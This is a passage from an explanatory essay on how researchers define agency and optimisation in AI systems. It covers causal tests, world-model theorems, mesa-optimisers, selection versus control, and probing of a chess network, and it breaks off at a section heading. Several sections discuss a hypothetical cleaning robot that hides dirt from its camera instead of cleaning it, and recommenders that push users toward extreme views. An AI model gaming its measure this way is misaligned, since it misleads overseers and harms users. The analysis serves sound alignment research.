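Researchers can use the method to check claims about what a system has an incentive to influence. A system that recommends content might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to please. To remove this incentive, Tom Everitt (one of Kenton's co-authors) and other researchers had earlier proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If its designers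 fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change its predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat connected. The thermostat will still switch the machine on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. It does not adapt, so it is not an agent by the causal definition. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

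Kenton and colleagues also concluded that most policies produced by reinforcement learning are not agents, although the training process is. A policy's weights stop changing when training ends. If someone then reverses a robot's steering, the policy carries on as before and the robot turns the wrong way, whereas training again with the reversed steering would produce a new policy. They admitted that having to consider a system's origins might seem inconvenient, but they thought it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

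These verdicts are awkward for anyone with Filan's problem. A frozen controller might choose its actions by predicting their results, using a model of the world learned in training and stored in its weights. If the steering changed, its predictions would be wrong, and it would fail the test if it couldn't correct them. A chess program would also fail if someone changed how bishops move without changing its code, however many continuations it examined before each move. Many people would still call that program an optimiser.

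Including the training process does not help either. Suppose the trainers reward the cleaning robot for floors that are actually clean, and retrain it after every experimental change. The resulting policies will tend to follow the reward, so the algorithm will identify a clean floor as the goal, but this is the goal of the training. Filan was worried about one finished controller whose own measure differs from the reward, and retraining replaces that controller.

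### Models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's weights are also fixed while people use it, but it can respond to new information. If a user tells a capable model that a program's "archive" command now deletes files and its "delete" command archives them, the model will choose commands accordingly. Kenton and colleagues regarded humans as clear cases of agents partly because one can explain a change to them in ordinary language and watch them adapt. The same experiment is now possible with language models, so a model can apparently meet the causal definition without retraining.

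One could object that this is adapting only in the weaker of Abel and colleagues' two senses, since the message about the commands is just another input to a fixed policy. But this objection would also apply to a person, if her policy includes everything she would do after reading any possible message. To count people as agents, we have to separate information about how the world has changed from the ordinary observations that a policy responds to. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this separation explicit by giving agents a description of the change alongside their observations and requiring them to act well without retraining.

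If this counts as adapting, agency comes in degrees. A thermostat with a switch for "heating" or "cooling" adapts to one change, which its designers foresaw. A language model adapts to far more changes, including some nobody foresaw. Still, coping with two swapped commands is little evidence that it would cope with reversed steering. Richens and Everitt investigated what a system must have learned if it can adapt to a very wide range of changes.

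### What an adaptable agent has to know

In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't learn by making random decisions and seeing who recovers, so to do well immediately she needs causal knowledge of how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Knowing which symptoms usually occur together is not enough, because the treatment may have changed those patterns.

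Richens and Everitt proved that an observer could recover such knowledge from the agent's decisions alone. A simplified case shows how. Suppose a doctor has to mark each patient's chart "infected" or "not infected" without doing any tests, and scores a point for each correct answer. If *r* is the proportion of patients with the infection, she should write "infected" on every chart when *r* is more than one half. Now an observer tells her that another clinic has cured a random fraction *m* of the patients. The proportion is now (1 − *m*)*r*, and the observer raises *m* until her answer changes:

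- If she switches at *m* = 3/8, then (1 − 3/8)*r* = 1/2, so *r* = 0.8.
- The observer repeats the experiment, saying that everyone on the ward first took a certain drug. If she now switches at *m* = 1/6, then *r* = 0.6.

Without seeing any patients, the observer has learned that the drug reduces infections from 80% to 60%. If the doctor's decisions are the best possible, they must contain this information.

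The theorem extends this to a full causal model, meaning a diagram of which variables affect which, and the probabilities. If we know an agent's best decisions under a large enough set of changes, we can recover the causal model of everything that affects the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find good decisions after any of these changes.

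The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent does well after every "local" change, which alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, and after every random mixture of such changes.
- The observer knows what counts as a good outcome.

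The theorem also excludes a few environments in which some variables happen to make no difference to the best decision. Richens and Everitt introduced the first assumption mainly to simplify the proof and expected that others could remove it. The third assumption is harder to meet, since no doctor or language model copes with every possible change. They expected that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned part of the causal model, but they did not prove this.

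### World models in agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) kept the environment the same and varied the agent's goals instead. Researchers now use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean the approximate probabilities that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state.

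Their agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several sequences. On every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is a failure rate relative to a perfect agent. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities never change. The agent can see the whole state and does not act at random. Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate any transition probability *P* from the agent's policy with a limited error:

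error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if a perfect agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals. The maximum error is the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one but can handle sequences of 501. An agent that often fails at long tasks must therefore still have quite an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays within a set limit. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the probability is 0.001, the perfect agent's maximum error at 51 sub-goals is about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

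The proof uses an algorithm that gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with a probability unknown to the observer. The observer tells the robot to push the door ten times and aim for one of two results: the door opens at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. The robot signals its choice with its first action. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

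Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. To open a door on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract even a partial world model from such an agent's policy.

A further test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents given more experience could handle longer sequences, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

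Ashby, who built the homeostat, had made a similar claim in 1970, when he and Conant published a theorem that people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that a certain kind of regulator has a policy without randomness. That policy could be to do the same thing in every state, which would hardly count as a model.

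*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that sometimes choose at random. Agents of the second kind must have a failure rate below one half, and the estimates they give are less accurate. The new version also requires success on a much smaller set of goals than the 2025 one.

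Richens and colleagues concluded that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two features of the world always change at the same moment, and one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing which is the cause, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. It needs to know which is the cause once somebody interferes with one of the features.

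### The giant lookup table

None of these theorems depends on how the agent works inside. A program could choose its actions by looking them up in a table that lists the best action for every combination of a goal and a history of observations and actions. It would make no predictions and compare no options, but it would meet the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, so an observer could extract an accurate world model from it by giving it either-or goals. "Contain" in the title *General agents contain world models* therefore means only that the information is in the policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

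If the table also had rows for announcements such as "the steering is now reversed", it would pass the causal test as well. It behaves like an agent in every situation it covers without computing its actions the way an agent does.

Such a table would be enormous. Even if each observation were a single yes or no, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible series of 100 observations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, each needing its own row. The size of a program can therefore be evidence about how it works. *Ruling out lookup tables* describes a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives. A lookup table would have to store a code for each input and each output. The codes for *N* different entries take up at least *N* log₂ *N* bits, however well they are compressed. This reaches a million when *N* is about 63,000, which covers about 31,500 inputs and their outputs.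 If the program gives the right answer for more inputs than this, it can't be a lookup table.

By the same reasoning, no language model is purely a lookup table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, far more than any file could list. But this does not show that a model plans, because a program can combine calculation with a small table. To square the last digit of a number, for instance, it could extract the digit and look up its square in a ten-row table. A commenter on *Ruling out lookup tables* argued that nearly all real programs are mixtures of this kind, and that which algorithm a program uses matters far more than whether it is a table. The reply was that knowing whether a program is a table can still help predict what it will do with untested inputs.

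### The agent structure problem

Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure. According to *Agent structure problem*, the idea that it probably does is a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair tried to make the conjecture more precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). His working hypothesis was that an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that determines which result it prefers.

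Altair imagined running every policy in a wide range of environments and keeping only those that perform well. The environments have to be varied because simple rules can succeed in simple environments. For example, always following the left-hand wall will lead to the exit in any maze without loops. He also proposed keeping only policies whose descriptions are no longer than *n*. This excludes giant lookup tables, though *n* must be large enough to allow at least one real agent.

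Suppose that we could score a policy's structure from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair hoped for a theorem of this form, for every policy that survives:

structure ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

Here *t* is how long the policies run, and δ is now how far a policy's performance falls short of ideal. The hope is that ε shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and performance gets closer to ideal. Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could then work out a lower bound on how agent-like its structure is. Altair stressed that this was not yet even a conjecture, because he had not defined most of the quantities, including the structure score. He would have found a disproof just as exciting as a proof.

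The discussion of John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) shows how hard it may be to define that score. Flint described an agent that starts with a rough plan and samples many possible models of the world. For each model, it adjusts the plan slightly in a direction that would help if the model were true, with larger adjustments for models that fit the evidence better. Repeating this eventually produces the same plan as working out what the world is like and then planning. But the agent never stores its overall view of the world, so someone searching its memory for a world model would not find one. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate.

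He also proposed a possible counterexample, in which a programmer who has found a security flaw sets a computer to wait a day and then take over many others on the internet. The computer has a large effect on distant machines without a world model or a plan. One reader answered that the script would fail as soon as someone fixed the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another. A second reader argued that such a script would almost never arise by chance, so we should count the programmer, who does have a world model, as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues treated the thermostat and its designers in much the same way. Flint replied that a human programmer is even less likely to arise by chance than the script.

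### Why a world model is not a goal

Finding a world model would identify only one part of an agent. *Defining agents* suggests that detecting an agent would probably also require finding where it represents its values. A weather model predicts storms without preferring sunshine, and a planner could use it equally well to protect an outdoor event or to disrupt one. In the 2025 theorem, the agent's goals come from outside, and its ability to pursue all of them reveals its world model.

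Richens and colleagues described a symmetry between an agent's environment, its goal and its policy, in which any two can help identify the third. Planning uses a model of the environment and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model of the environment to infer the goal. Their method uses a policy and its goals to recover the model. An observer who knows neither a system's beliefs nor its goal can't simply apply the last two methods in turn, because each requires the other's result.

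The developer of the cleaning robot is in a better position, since she knows how floors and dust sheets work. But inverse reinforcement learning can generally identify a goal fully only from behaviour in several environments, and here those would have to include some in which a clean floor and a clear camera image don't always occur together. Two robots with the same world model could both correctly predict that pulling the sheet over a stain would hide it from the camera without removing it from the floor, yet one would clean the stain and the other would cover it.

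## Optimisation as search inside the system

The two cleaning robots rank the same options differently. The ranking happens inside each robot, so some researchers have proposed looking for it there instead of inferring it from behaviour. In the best-known proposal, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through a set of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

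### What the definition includes

Gradient descent meets this definition, since it searches through possible weights and its program contains the formula for the error. A route planner that compares ways across a city by travel time also meets it. A bottle cap does not, because nothing in it compares options. Its designer did the searching, by considering different ways to close a bottle. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether the cap is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so it doesn't matter how well it keeps water in or how many bits Yudkowsky's formula gives it. They also thought that image classifiers generally do no optimising of their own, although training has optimised them for accuracy.

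To see what would meet the definition, suppose the cleaning robot finds a stain near a dust sheet and has three options:

| Option | Dirt the camera would register | Dirt on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub the stain | 5 | 5 |
| Pull the sheet over the stain | 0 | 40 |
| Leave the stain | 40 | 40 |

A robot is an optimiser if it predicts the camera reading for each option and picks the option with the lowest reading. It will pull the sheet over the stain, while a robot that follows the rule "scrub anything dark" is not an optimiser and will clean the floor.

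Hubinger and colleagues gave TreeQN as an example of a real network that plans. Its designers built in a tree search, so it predicts where various series of actions would lead before it chooses an action. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in the possibility that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network without anyone building it in.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that searches in this way a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent hidden inside it. The training process that produced the network is the base optimiser. The base objective is the measure that training uses to choose between networks. The mesa-objective is the measure that the network uses to choose between outputs, so a network that does not search has no mesa-objective. For the robot that covers the stain,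 the base objective is a clean floor and the mesa-objective is a low camera reading.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, or formally, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, which gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. The brick is always optimal by this measure, but, as with Dennett's lectern, knowing this is not useful. An optimiser is more likely to have a behavioural objective worth knowing, because it selects its outputs for their scores.

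The two objectives can differ when a system has false beliefs. The woman who wrongly believes that her button creates paintings behaves as if she wanted to destroy them, but the objective she uses to choose is to create them. The outcome criterion got her case wrong, but looking at how she chooses gives the right answer. The same approach also works for Filan's game of Go, because he is comparing moves whether or not a better player is waiting to take over.

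In principle, the definition also satisfies Filan's conditions, since it does not depend on the observer and one can apply it before running the system. In practice, Hubinger and colleagues admitted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser, because researchers understood little of what happens inside networks and nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimiser". Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and acknowledged that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

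### Selection and control

Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. A selection process scores many options before settling on one. Simulated annealing, for example, is a standard search algorithm that constructs a candidate, scores it, and tries another. A bad candidate wastes some time but does no other harm, because only the final choice matters.

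A control process steers along a single path and cannot try again. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile. Each turn it makes affects where it will end up and which turns are still possible, and it gets full feedback only when it has hit or missed.

Optimisation is easier to measure in a selection process than in a controller. If a program scores 1,024 designs and outputs the best, its choice represents 10 bits of optimisation. The program already specifies the options and how good each one is, so an observer doesn't have to decide either. To measure the missile's optimisation, an observer has to decide what would have happened without the guidance system. The missile might have flown straight on, turned at random or never left the ground. The observer may also have to guess the missile's target. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's friend driving to the airport, because the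 friend is also a controller.

Demski tried to make the distinction between selection and control exact but found exceptions to every version. Selection processes often get perfect feedback on each option, but gradient descent, which is a selection process, usually works from noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In selection, trying one option usually doesn't change how good the others are. But this is also true of the problem that UCB solves, where an option's chance of paying out does not depend on earlier choices. Demski counts that problem as control because every payoff along the way matters. UCB itself mixes selection and control, since at each step it scores every option and picks the highest.

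Demski's favourite version of the distinction between selection and control was that only the end result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. Natural selection does not fit this version, because it is clearly a selection process but has no final output. Demski considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system, and said in the end that he was "probably still somewhat confused" about them.

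### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski compared five systems, each more sophisticated than the one before:

| System | What it adds | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Nothing: it has no real sensors or means of acting | No |
| Thermostat | A sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting errors | No |
| Plant | Many sensors and responses, with no obvious target stored anywhere | No |
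| Guided missile | A simple world model that tracks the target | Probably not |
| Chess program | A search through possible moves | Yes |

Only the chess program is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A thermostat usually stores its target temperature, but it does not compare options. Demski described a plant as a very complex thermostat, and thought it relatively agent-like because it achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings. The missile is harder to exclude because it may represent where its target is and work out how to get there. Demski guessed that it calculates its course from a formula. If so, it isn't searching and has no mesa-objective.

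A game of chess is a control problem, since a player can't take moves back, but a chess program chooses each move by selection. Demski agreed that such a program is clearly agent-like, but he thought simpler systems that don't search can be agent-like too. He did not say exactly where the line falls. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and anything with elaborate feedback a high one, whether or not it searches. Flint's definition of an optimising system, published the following year, similarly excludes the capped bottle and includes the tree.

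### Why powerful controllers often search

A controller with a world model can try out its options in the model, where a crash or a lost game uses only computing time. It can't do this in the world, because every attempt there has real consequences. According to Demski, searching inside a model is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. The search can be only as good as the model, so the plan that works best in the model may still fail in reality. The system can therefore be judged both as a selector, by how good its choices are according to the model, and as a controller, by what happens in the world.

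Search also produces controllers. For example, engineers train a network to steer a robot by trying many versions in a simulator. A search limited to a few trials also involves a control problem, because each trial uses up resources. Some search algorithms therefore build a model of which options are likely to score well and use it to pick the next one to try.

A search can take place among real objects as well as in a model. Suppose someone wants to find the heaviest rock in a pile, excluding any over 5 kg. She can use a balance to discard every rock heavier than a 5 kg weight, then compare the rest to find the heaviest. Or she can weigh all the rocks first, write down 3.1, 4.8, 5.6 and 4.2 kg, and go through the list in the same way. Both methods use the same algorithm and find the 4.8 kg rock, but she searches the rocks themselves in the first and a model of them, the list of weights,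 in the second.

The list takes extra work, and it will be wrong if the scales are faulty. But she can make it before she knows the question and reuse it for others, such as which two rocks together weigh 9 kg. Searching in a model is therefore more useful for a system that has to pursue many different goals.

This distinction does not quite match Demski's. Evolution is a selection process, but it searches in the world, by producing real organisms. The distinction also blurs on close inspection, because a written list is part of the world too, and the two methods arguably differ only in where they store the information.

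### What counts as search

Suppose a heater has power settings from 0 to 10, each unit of power warms the room by one degree, and the room is at 16 degrees. One controller predicts the temperature for each of the 11 settings and chooses the one that brings the room closest to the target of 20. Another subtracts 16 from 20 and uses the result as the setting. Both set the power to 4. Both store the target, so changing it to 19 would make them set the power to 3. But only the first controller searches through possible settings, so only the first is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

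The difference can matter when conditions change. If each unit of power now adds only half a degree, the searching controller can find the right setting, 8, once that figure is updated in its model, while the other controller needs a new formula. But a more general formula, which divided the difference in temperature by the warming per unit, would also have needed only the new figure. Whether a system searches is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will adapt.

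Training can also do the searching in advance. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish optimisation during training, which finds good heuristics, from optimisation that the network does while it runs. Orseau and colleagues thought that AlphaGo's policy network deserved the intentional stance. By the internal definition, however, the network is only an optimised object, like a lookup table of good moves, unless its weights contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution has already selected, whereas human brains also search for new plans.

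Under a loose enough definition of search, almost anything searches. A bacterium with separate built-in responses to heat, light and salt could be described as searching a three-dimensional map, even though it only reacts to three sensors. This vagueness has troubled people trying to find mesa-optimisers in practice. *Searching for Search* (2022) discusses how to look for them in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and reports continued confusion after some time spent thinking about the topic. A reply, *searching for searching for search* (2024), calls the whole project "conceptually fraught", perhaps too fraught to be worth pursuing.

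### Whether the objective has to be in one place

A programmer can point to the lines of code that score positions in a chess program, but nobody can do the same for a person's goals. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, and "messy" if the two are mixed together. A messy system could pursue its goal effectively even though a search of its weights would not find an objective function.

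Ngo has since questioned whether goals are best described as objective functions. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes that an intelligent agent has a goal-model, which is like a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. An objective function scores every possible outcome, usually by simple features such as how much people consume, whereas a goal-model describes one desired outcome in depth. An architect may know exactly how the parts of her ideal cathedral should fit together, but be unable to give a different cathedral a meaningful score or say how she would trade a chance of one cathedral against a chance of another. Instead, she keeps changing the design to bring it closer to her ideal. Ngo compares her to a rocket that keeps checking whether it is on course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

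If this is right, a highly capable system could pursue a goal without scoring its options, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition would not cover it. But Ngo thinks this kind of steering works best when the system is already close to its goal. A school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it and first has to select a plan. One commenter objected that even this is control in Demski's sense, because the student will have only one career. Ngo called his idea "fairly inchoate", since he does not know exactly what a world model is.

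Another commenter on *On Goal-Models* gave the example of the decision transformer, a network that learns to predict records of behaviour, such as games played on an Atari console. To make it play well, a user tells it that the player eventually wins and has it predict the player's next move. It has no reward function and does not compare the results of different moves, yet it plays reasonably well. Unlike a good planner, it can confuse moves that cause a win with moves that merely tend to accompany one, and it does not reliably choose the move most likely to win.

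### What an agent needs besides search

A satnav searches for fast routes, so it is an optimiser by the internal definition, but few people would call it an agent. Ngo complained in 2020 that the definition also fails to separate gradient descent, which makes one small improvement after another, from a person making a plan. He listed six abilities that contribute to goal-directedness, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

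- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between them by the value of their results.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** all its parts work towards the plan that it judges best.
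- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these. A satnav is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around traffic jams. A chess program plans well, but only about the board, and it does not represent itself as part of a larger world. People have all six but are often not fully coherent, as when someone wants to quit smoking and also wants a cigarette. Ngo included scale because he was interested in which systems might seek power, and he offered the list as a starting point, not a complete definition.

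Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, started from living things and did not require search. They set three conditions. An agent must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, it must be an active source of its interactions with them, and it must regulate those interactions by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. They tested these conditions on five cases:

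| Case | Maintains itself | Active source | Follows its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell absorbing water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on the tremor is about the tremor only, since the same person is an agent when she picks up a cup.

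The second condition was difficult to define, and Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with its surroundings. An agent need not supply most of the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Measuring whether the system or its surroundings has more influence on events is not enough either, because gravity governs almost the whole descent for both a diver and a person who falls off a cliff. The diver acts by jumping, which changes the conditions under which gravity affects her.

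A bacterium gets its norm from the need to stay alive. Its chemical reactions depend on each other and on a supply of food, so swimming the wrong way is a failure for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to choose an agent's boundary and goal. A possible answer is that a living thing establishes both by keeping itself alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, adds that goals take the place of equilibria in such systems, which would distinguish the bacterium from a ball that comes to rest in a valley.

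Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since other networks of processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, might also sustain themselves. Ordinary robots do not sustain themselves, because their designers decide where the robot ends and what it is for. The criteria fit Filan's problem poorly, because a bacterium that never compares two plans would count as an agent, but a controller that searched for ways to hide dirt without maintaining itself would not.

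In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a different requirement. They distinguish systems that react without memory, systems that have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They argue that only the third kind can be agents. A chess program with fixed code would fail this test however many moves ahead it looked. A thermostat also fails, but it is unclear which of the first two groups it belongs to. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in the first and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although engineers often use the two terms for the same thing.

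### Whether a pure optimiser can be an agent

Most of these accounts treat optimisation as part of agency, or at least as compatible with it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a pure optimiser cannot be an agent, because norms cannot govern it. A system governed by norms must treat some limits as absolute instead of weighing them against benefits, and must be able to stop before crossing one without first calculating whether stopping would score better. In Sarma's example, a plane's instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot goes on calculating the best course from meaningless numbers, whereas a human pilot stops because it would be wrong to continue.

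Sarma argues that an optimiser can do neither, because it puts all values on one scale and always chooses the highest total. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma applies this argument to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training adjusts the first model towards higher scores. Sarma concludes that the resulting models are instruments and that no amount of further training of this kind could make them agents.

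The arithmetic is correct for a system that maximises the sum of its values, but language models probably do not work this way. Training uses the scores to adjust the weights, and the finished model does not normally calculate them when it writes an answer. Sarma makes a similar point in defence of humans, arguing that evolution optimised people for reproduction but produced brains that work by their own logic. The same could be true of a trained network. How a network was trained does not settle whether it maximises anything, which is why Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective of the training process from that of the trained model.

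An optimiser can also have absolute limits. A planner could discard every forbidden plan before comparing the rest, and stop if none were left. Sarma regards this as managing an instrument from outside, and argues that even a system that ranks one value above another must have a threshold at which it turns to the lower value. But in a strict ranking, the lower value only breaks ties, so no amount of it can make up for any loss of the higher one. Sarma's better objection, which applies to fixed lists rather than to optimisation, is that a list of forbidden plans can't cover every new situation, whereas someone who understands a norm can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw.

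Sarma is mainly concerned with responsibility, for example when lawyers submit a brief containing court cases that a chatbot invented. For that purpose, it may make sense to reserve the word "agent" for something that can itself be at fault. But a cleaning robot that searches for actions that give the lowest camera reading will cover the stain whether people call it an agent or an instrument.

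## Evidence of planning and goals in trained networks

A cleaning robot that ranks its options by their predicted camera readings does the ranking in its activations, the numbers that the units of its network pass to one another while processing an input. Researchers have recorded and changed these numbers in networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write text. Some of these networks represent moves or words several steps before producing them. It is harder to establish whether any of them meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires a search for outputs that score high on an explicitly represented objective.

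### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as the next turn a robot will make. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information. A probe might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the activations, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on only the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random weights.

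Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it detects. A passenger can predict where a train is going from the sign on its front, but changing the sign would not change the train's route. To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what the network does. They can set activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching), or add a chosen set of numbers to them (steering).

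Probing and patching can give different results for the same network. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 language models as they completed rhyming couplets. Probes at the break between the two lines could predict the coming rhyme in all three families, and they did better on larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the activations at the break, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on them.

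### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a search program uses a neural network. The network also plays well without the search program, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It passes the position through its 15 layers once and outputs a move. As with AlphaGo's policy network, the question is whether training has encoded a search in its weights.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a chess-playing network takes later moves into account. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece (move 1), the opponent captures it (move 2), and the player makes a winning reply (move 3). The network keeps separate activations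 for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed position. They measured how much this changed the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the network gives that move.

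In the tenth layer, patching the square where move 3 would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the square where move 1 lands and the square that differed between the positions, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. So the network's choice of move 1 depends on information stored at the destination of move 3. A probe could also predict move 3 from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

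Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search, because they had followed only one line of play and had not tested whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same engine and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence of moves. How much it looks ahead varies a lot with the position. Considering several sequences is closer to search, but to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition the network would also have to choose among them by how well they score.

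Some evidence suggests that this network doesn't always choose its moves that way. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have made the correct move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally, since the same patching and probing experiments gave results similar to those on solved puzzles.

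The errors arose because the later layers favoured safe, quiet moves over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed in this way. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety was sometimes right.

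The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would therefore nearly always have chosen the correct one. The network contains look-ahead and a way to score positions, but its choice of move does not consistently follow from them. This is a problem for Filan's hope of checking a controller by inspecting its algorithm, because finding a planning algorithm in the weights does not guarantee that the controller will act on the plans that algorithm produces.

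### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

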